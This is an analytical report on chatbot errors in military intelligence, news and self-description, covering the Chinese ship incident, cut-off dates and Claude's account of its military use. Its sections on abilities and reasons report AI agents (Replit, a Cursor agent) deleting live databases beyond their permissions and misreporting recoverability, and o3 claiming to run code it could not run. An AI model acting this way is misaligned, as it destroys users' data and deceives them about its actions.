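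Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been gathering more systematic evidence since February 2026. Just before it publishes a fact-check, it asks Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about the claim, partly to learn how its own articles affect the answers. It has found multiple errors, including answers that wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel.

The strongest evidence against the volume account comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false Russian, Chinese and Iranian narratives that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. By then, at least one pro-Kremlin site had used generative AI to increase its output. If the volume account were right, chatbots should have been doing worse, but NPR judged that they did "surprisingly well". NPR was more worried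 about the AI summaries above some search results. Developers may have become better at filtering out such sites, which would also explain why Le Chat did so badly a few months earlier. The data-void account seems more likely for general questions about a war, but it is still unclear how chatbots treat the network's own stories.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN disclosed a much more dangerous error. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an intelligence report from that spring, during the war with Iran, which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Other outlets' summaries of the CNN story give this sequence:

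1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch.
2. The chatbot's answer combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and distributed it.
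4. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and called the operation off.

CNN's account relies on unnamed sources. Many outlets have repeated it, but they all depend on CNN, so they count as one source. The Pentagon and the Pacific command didn't respond to CNN's questions. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't check one source's description of the report as "entirely false".

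It is also not publicly known which chatbot the analyst used. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions GenAI.mil but says it may not have been the tool. News accounts disagree on how the chatbot got its information. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it the signals intelligence. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says the chatbot itself drew on secret material in government holdings. If so, it had access to classified data and was probably a government system, or a commercial model running inside one.

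The analyst had the first chance to stop the error, and could have compared the chatbot's answer with the wording of the manifest and asked a specialist in nuclear materials whether the identification made sense. The next chance came during formatting, when AI was used a second time. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating reports in this format as reliable. The formatting added no evidence, but it made the claim look like the product of ordinary analysis. A line stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have warned every later reader.

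A second analyst could also have traced the claim back to the original intelligence before the report went out, and commanders could have asked for that check before any aircraft took off. Officials found the mistake by looking harder at the intelligence behind the report, which suggests that an earlier check could have found it too. Sources cited in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* say there are no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly.

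The chatbot drew a false conclusion from intelligence it had been given about the cargo, so a high score on a closed-book test of military knowledge would have been little reassurance. Tests in which models work from supplied material are more relevant. In the WARBENCH trials, which were of this kind, Claude's decisions became much worse when some of the reports conflicted. One of CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. How often they occur is unknown, because nobody has published how many intelligence reports analysts write with AI, or what share of those reports turn out to be wrong.

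## Cases in which chatbots described themselves wrongly

There is no overall count of chatbots' everyday statements about themselves. The evidence is individual reports, such as the one of Gemini grading itself too highly at the War College. These reports can show that errors happen, but not how often. People also share failures more readily than correct answers. Suppose chatbots describe themselves a million times and are wrong 1 per cent of the time. If users publish one in a hundred of the wrong answers and one in a hundred thousand of the right ones, about 110 examples become public, and 91 per cent of those are errors.

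Errors are also more likely to be reported if somebody can catch them. In most of the cases below, a record outside the model contradicted what the model had written. False statements about a model's reasons or feelings usually can't be checked against anything, and few people test a chatbot's claim that it can't do something.

### Abilities

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tested such a claim. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent (a model that can act through tools) writes and runs code on request. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

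Replit has a rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state. According to Lemkin's posts, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), the agent told him that it had destroyed every earlier version and that rollback did not cover databases. He then found that the rollback worked. Fortune's account is slightly different, reporting that he recovered the data "manually", but in both accounts he recovered what the agent had said was lost.

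The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's own documentation, which also contradicts the agent. It says that a rollback includes "any database changes". Programmers often warn each other that a deleted database is gone for good unless someone kept a backup, and the agent may have applied this general advice to a product that works differently. The conversation was also full of admissions of failure by then, so more bad news would have been a likely continuation.

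The agent correctly said that it had deleted data, as Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed. It also claimed to have destroyed "months of work in seconds", but Lemkin had written on 17 July, the day before he posted about the deletion, that he was on his seventh day of building software this way. The claim can hardly be true unless the agent meant data that he had collected earlier. The agent also reported that it had panicked, which nobody can check.

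The false claim about rollback could have done the most harm, since a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such statements. Masad announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a planning-only mode. These changes make the product safer, but they don't address how the agent describes its abilities.

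A model can also claim an ability it lacks. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one exchange it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. The testers could tell this was false because they knew which tools the model had. Training text contains many reports by programmers who ran a script and described the output, and a model can learn to write such a report without running anything. Users can check whether a chatbot ran code by looking for the program and its output in the service's own display, if it has one, because asking the chatbot only produces another self-report.

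### Reasons

X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025. When users asked why, Grok gave conflicting explanations, including a technical fault and its own statements about Gaza. Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, wrote that the suspension was an error and that Grok did not know the reason for it. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, but X was in a position to know why it had suspended the account.

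This error is easier to explain than Claude's wrong account of how it adds numbers. Claude's addition took place inside the model, but the suspension happened on X's systems, so Grok could not have found the reason by introspection. Grok had been asked for an explanation, and it could find posts in which users guessed at one.

A similar case from 2026 involves Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to a customer who posts as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single command to the hosting provider. When asked to explain itself, the agent produced what the customer calls a written confession, which listed the safety rules it had violated.

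The customer can check the rules listed in this confession against the instructions the agent had received, and the provider's log should show which command the agent sent. But neither record can show why the agent sent it. If the conversation contained the rules and the command, the model could have written a fluent confession even if the rules had played no part in what it did. The post is also one side's account of a dispute, since its author blames two companies for the loss.

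### Identity and training

In March 2023 a user asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, where its training data came from. *Don't trust AI to talk accurately about itself* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the reply, which listed "data from Google Search, Gmail, and other products". The idea that Google had trained a chatbot on private email alarmed many people, and Google denied it on 21 March.

Google had an obvious interest in denying this, but its earlier paper on LaMDA, the model behind Bard, lists the text used in pre-training. Half was dialogue from public forums. English Wikipedia, programming sites and a public collection of web text each made up an eighth, and other web pages made up the rest. The list contains no email, though Google could have added other data while turning LaMDA into Bard. Willison adds that large technology companies tightly control staff access to private data,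 and that a chatbot that leaked people's secrets would be a disaster for Google.

The denial is therefore much more credible than the chatbot's answer. Willison thinks the error arose because, once the reply contained the words "Google's internal data", the names of Google's products were likely to come next. Bard could search the web, but it either didn't do so here or misrepresented what it found.

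TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* (2024) reports that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, identified itself as ChatGPT and described itself as a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek's own release of the model contradicts this. The model also gave instructions for OpenAI's programming interface when asked about DeepSeek's.

The error was intermittent. Neowin cites a test by the AI researcher Lucas Beyer in which five of the model's eight answers identified it as ChatGPT and three identified it correctly. With so few answers, the true error rate could be from about 31 to 86 per cent. When Willison first asked the model what it was, it answered that it was based on GPT-4. He later asked "what deepseek model are you?" and got the right answer, but that question included the developer's name. Leaving the name out and asking several times is a better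 test of whether a model identifies itself correctly.

DeepSeek had revealed little about its training data, so the cause is uncertain. TechCrunch thinks the training set most likely included a lot of text generated by ChatGPT, which could have happened by accident because the web contains so much of it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, points out that other models trained on such text by accident would not necessarily reproduce OpenAI's customised messages. She would not be surprised if DeepSeek had deliberately trained its model partly on the output of OpenAI's models.

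The Army's TRACLM had picked up the same mistake from chatbot data that its developers added on purpose, so her explanation is plausible, though unproven. When users wrote to Google's Gemini in Mandarin, it made a similar mistake and claimed to be a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Chinese text about chatbots may well mention Baidu's more often than Google's. These are all old models, and the reports don't show whether their successors make the same errors.

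#### Stated cut-offs

Errors about cut-off dates are easier to study, because Pęzik and colleagues recorded the answers of 35 models. Of the 23 models whose developers had published a date, six gave the same month as the developer and 17 gave an earlier one. If the errors were random, some models should have given a later month, but none did. The pattern fits the explanation that models repeat dates from text about older systems. Another likely cause is that people keep writing about events for years, so the training text contains relatively little about the last months before a cut-off.

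| Model | Cut-off the model gave | Cut-off the developer gave | Last drop in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) | September 2022 | April 2024 | March 2024 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2021 | October 2023 | September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2024 | January 2025 | June 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | July 2024 | none | July 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |

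Among the 17 models that disagreed with their developers about the date, the developer's date was closer to the last measured drop for 11, and the model's own answer was closer for six, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The developer's date is still safer, because the models' worst errors were larger than the developers'.

A model's agreement with its developer isn't independent confirmation either. Llama 3.3 may have given December 2023 as its knowledge cutoff because Meta's template puts that date in front of the conversation. Its scores had already dropped by September.

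*Dated Data* shows how a developer can report a date in good faith and still mislead users. Its method relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here n is the number of word fragments in the text, and p is the probability the model gives each fragment based on the ones before it. A model that gave every fragment a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Text that closely resembles the training data has a low perplexity.

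The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version, left out the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of results, and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cut-off for Wikipedia.

For three models trained on a collection called the Pile, this gave March 2020, which is the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. The RedPajama model's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest for versions from 2019. The data also included web collections with many older copies of the same articles. Developers use programs to remove duplicates, but these programs miss copies that differ slightly, so the old versions can outnumber the new one. The developers of another model, Falcon-RW,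 had excluded Wikipedia's own site. The model still matched versions from around January 2020 best, because other websites had copied the articles.

These models were small and are now old, but the newer ones in the table above show similar gaps.

### A chatbot's account of its own military use

The journalist Shane Harris asked Claude, "how do you feel about the U.S. military using you to select targets?" The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* quotes the reply as Harris read it to an audience in Amsterdam. Claude called the use "genuinely troubling", described itself as part of a system that generates coordinates for air strikes, and linked those strikes to the deaths of "more than 170 children at a school in Tehran".

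The reply refers to a missile strike on an elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. It contains at least five claims that need separate checks.

| Claim in the reply | What the record shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the school was in Tehran | it was in Minab, in southern Iran | contradicted |
| more than 170 children died | reported totals are 168 and 156, and include adults | contradicted |
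| Claude is part of a system that generates coordinates for air strikes | the press reports that the military used Claude to identify targets, but the details are undisclosed | supported in outline, otherwise not checkable |
| its purpose is to be helpful, harmless and honest | Anthropic uses these words for its aims | supported |
| it finds the use troubling | there is no outside record of a feeling | not checkable |

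The New Republic attributes the total of 168 to Iranian authorities, as reported by the BBC, and to Amnesty International, which drew on video, satellite images and its own sources. An Iranian prosecutor later gave a final toll of 156, which included 120 students, 26 teachers and seven parents. Even if all 168 had been children, Claude's figure would still be too high. The exact toll remains uncertain, and The New Republic relied on a Google machine translation of the prosecutor's statement. But *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) also puts the number of children killed at about 120.

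The causes of the two errors are uncertain. Tehran is by far the most prominent place name in writing about Iran, so a model that lacked the right town would probably name the capital. The number may have come from an early report, or from one that counted all the dead.

The New Republic's article is an opinion piece, and its claims need checking too. It calls the errors "lies", although a model can write a false sentence without intent to deceive. It refers to "the missiles it directs", which goes well beyond what is known about Claude's role, and accuses the military of attacking Iran with lethal autonomous weapons. According to Stan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a human makes the final decision in this use of Claude. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but the article offers no evidence against it.

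#### What the press has established

Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* reports that the US military used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Two unnamed sources told Axios the military used Claude during the operation as well as in the preparations. Axios could not confirm what Claude did.

The main source on Iran is The Wall Street Journal. The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) quotes the Journal's report that the uses included "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Angelo (2026), in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, relies on the same report, so the two articles aren't independent evidence. The Business Times points out that nobody has disclosed what "target identification" meant in practice.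 It could mean proposing places to strike, or sorting information about places that officers had already chosen.

Anthropic hasn't supplied the missing information. Its spokesperson told Axios that the company could not comment on whether Claude, or any other model, was used in a specific operation. According to Stan, Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike.

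#### What the model could have known

Claude could have learned about the strike and the reported uses from news articles in its training text, a search, or the conversation. Harris's account, as The New Republic relays it, doesn't specify the model version, whether search was on, or what he had written before the question.

The public chatbot could not have had any memory of the work. Answering a question doesn't change a model's weights, and a new conversation starts without any record of other users' sessions. A copy of Claude on a classified network may have processed thousands of documents about Iran, but nothing from them would appear in a public user's conversation. A later model could learn about that work from records of it only if someone trained the model on them, and a company has no ordinary way to use classified records for a public product. Claude's statement that it was part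 of a targeting system was therefore no more reliable than press reports, and probably less so, since it got the town wrong.

The question also presupposed that Claude was being used this way and that it had feelings about it. The use was real, according to the press, but Claude might have accepted an invented one too. A researcher could test this by asking Claude, in a new conversation, how it feels about the Icelandic army using it to select targets, since Iceland has no army. If Claude replied that it found this troubling, its answer to Harris would be very weak evidence of anything except a tendency to accept what a question assumes. A neutral question would be whether any armed force uses Claude, and what published evidence there is.

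A tester could also ask how proud Claude is of its military work. If it expressed pride in one conversation and distress in another, the wording of the question would most likely explain both. Consistent replies wouldn't prove that the feeling was real, because Anthropic trains Claude's character and could have taught it to answer that way.

### Answers that go out of date

A model can be wrong about its military use even if its training text was accurate. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a training cut-off of October 2023, three months before OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on military uses. If a user had asked that version about the policy on the day it was released, an answer based on its training text would have been about seven months out of date.

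Later models would need a different answer almost every year. Asked "Does the US military use ChatGPT?", a model could reasonably have answered "not officially" if its training text ended before OpenAI's contract of June 2025, "there is a contract" if it ended between the contract and ChatGPT's launch on GenAI.mil, or "yes" if it ended after the launch.

Some facts change faster than chatbots can be retrained. When Axios wrote about the Venezuela raid, Anthropic's model was the only leading one available on the Pentagon's classified systems, and OpenAI, Google and xAI were still negotiating. By 3 March 2026, Angelo was reporting that xAI had reached a deal to put Grok on classified systems, that OpenAI had also signed a deal, and that Anthropic's partnership had collapsed the week before. A chatbot that had found only the Axios article would have given a well-sourced answer that was a few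 weeks out of date.

Hours before the strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to The Business Times. The military used it anyway, because replacing it in the Pentagon's systems would have taken months. A chatbot that retrieved the order that day and concluded that the armed forces no longer used Claude would have been wrong, even though its source was official and current.

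Users are less likely to notice outdated knowledge when they ask for advice than when they ask for news. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The answer relied on older, less protective US standards and omitted that this level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. It included no caveat that the information might be out of date. A chatbot could give a similarly outdated answer about how often a military unit must inspect its vehicles.
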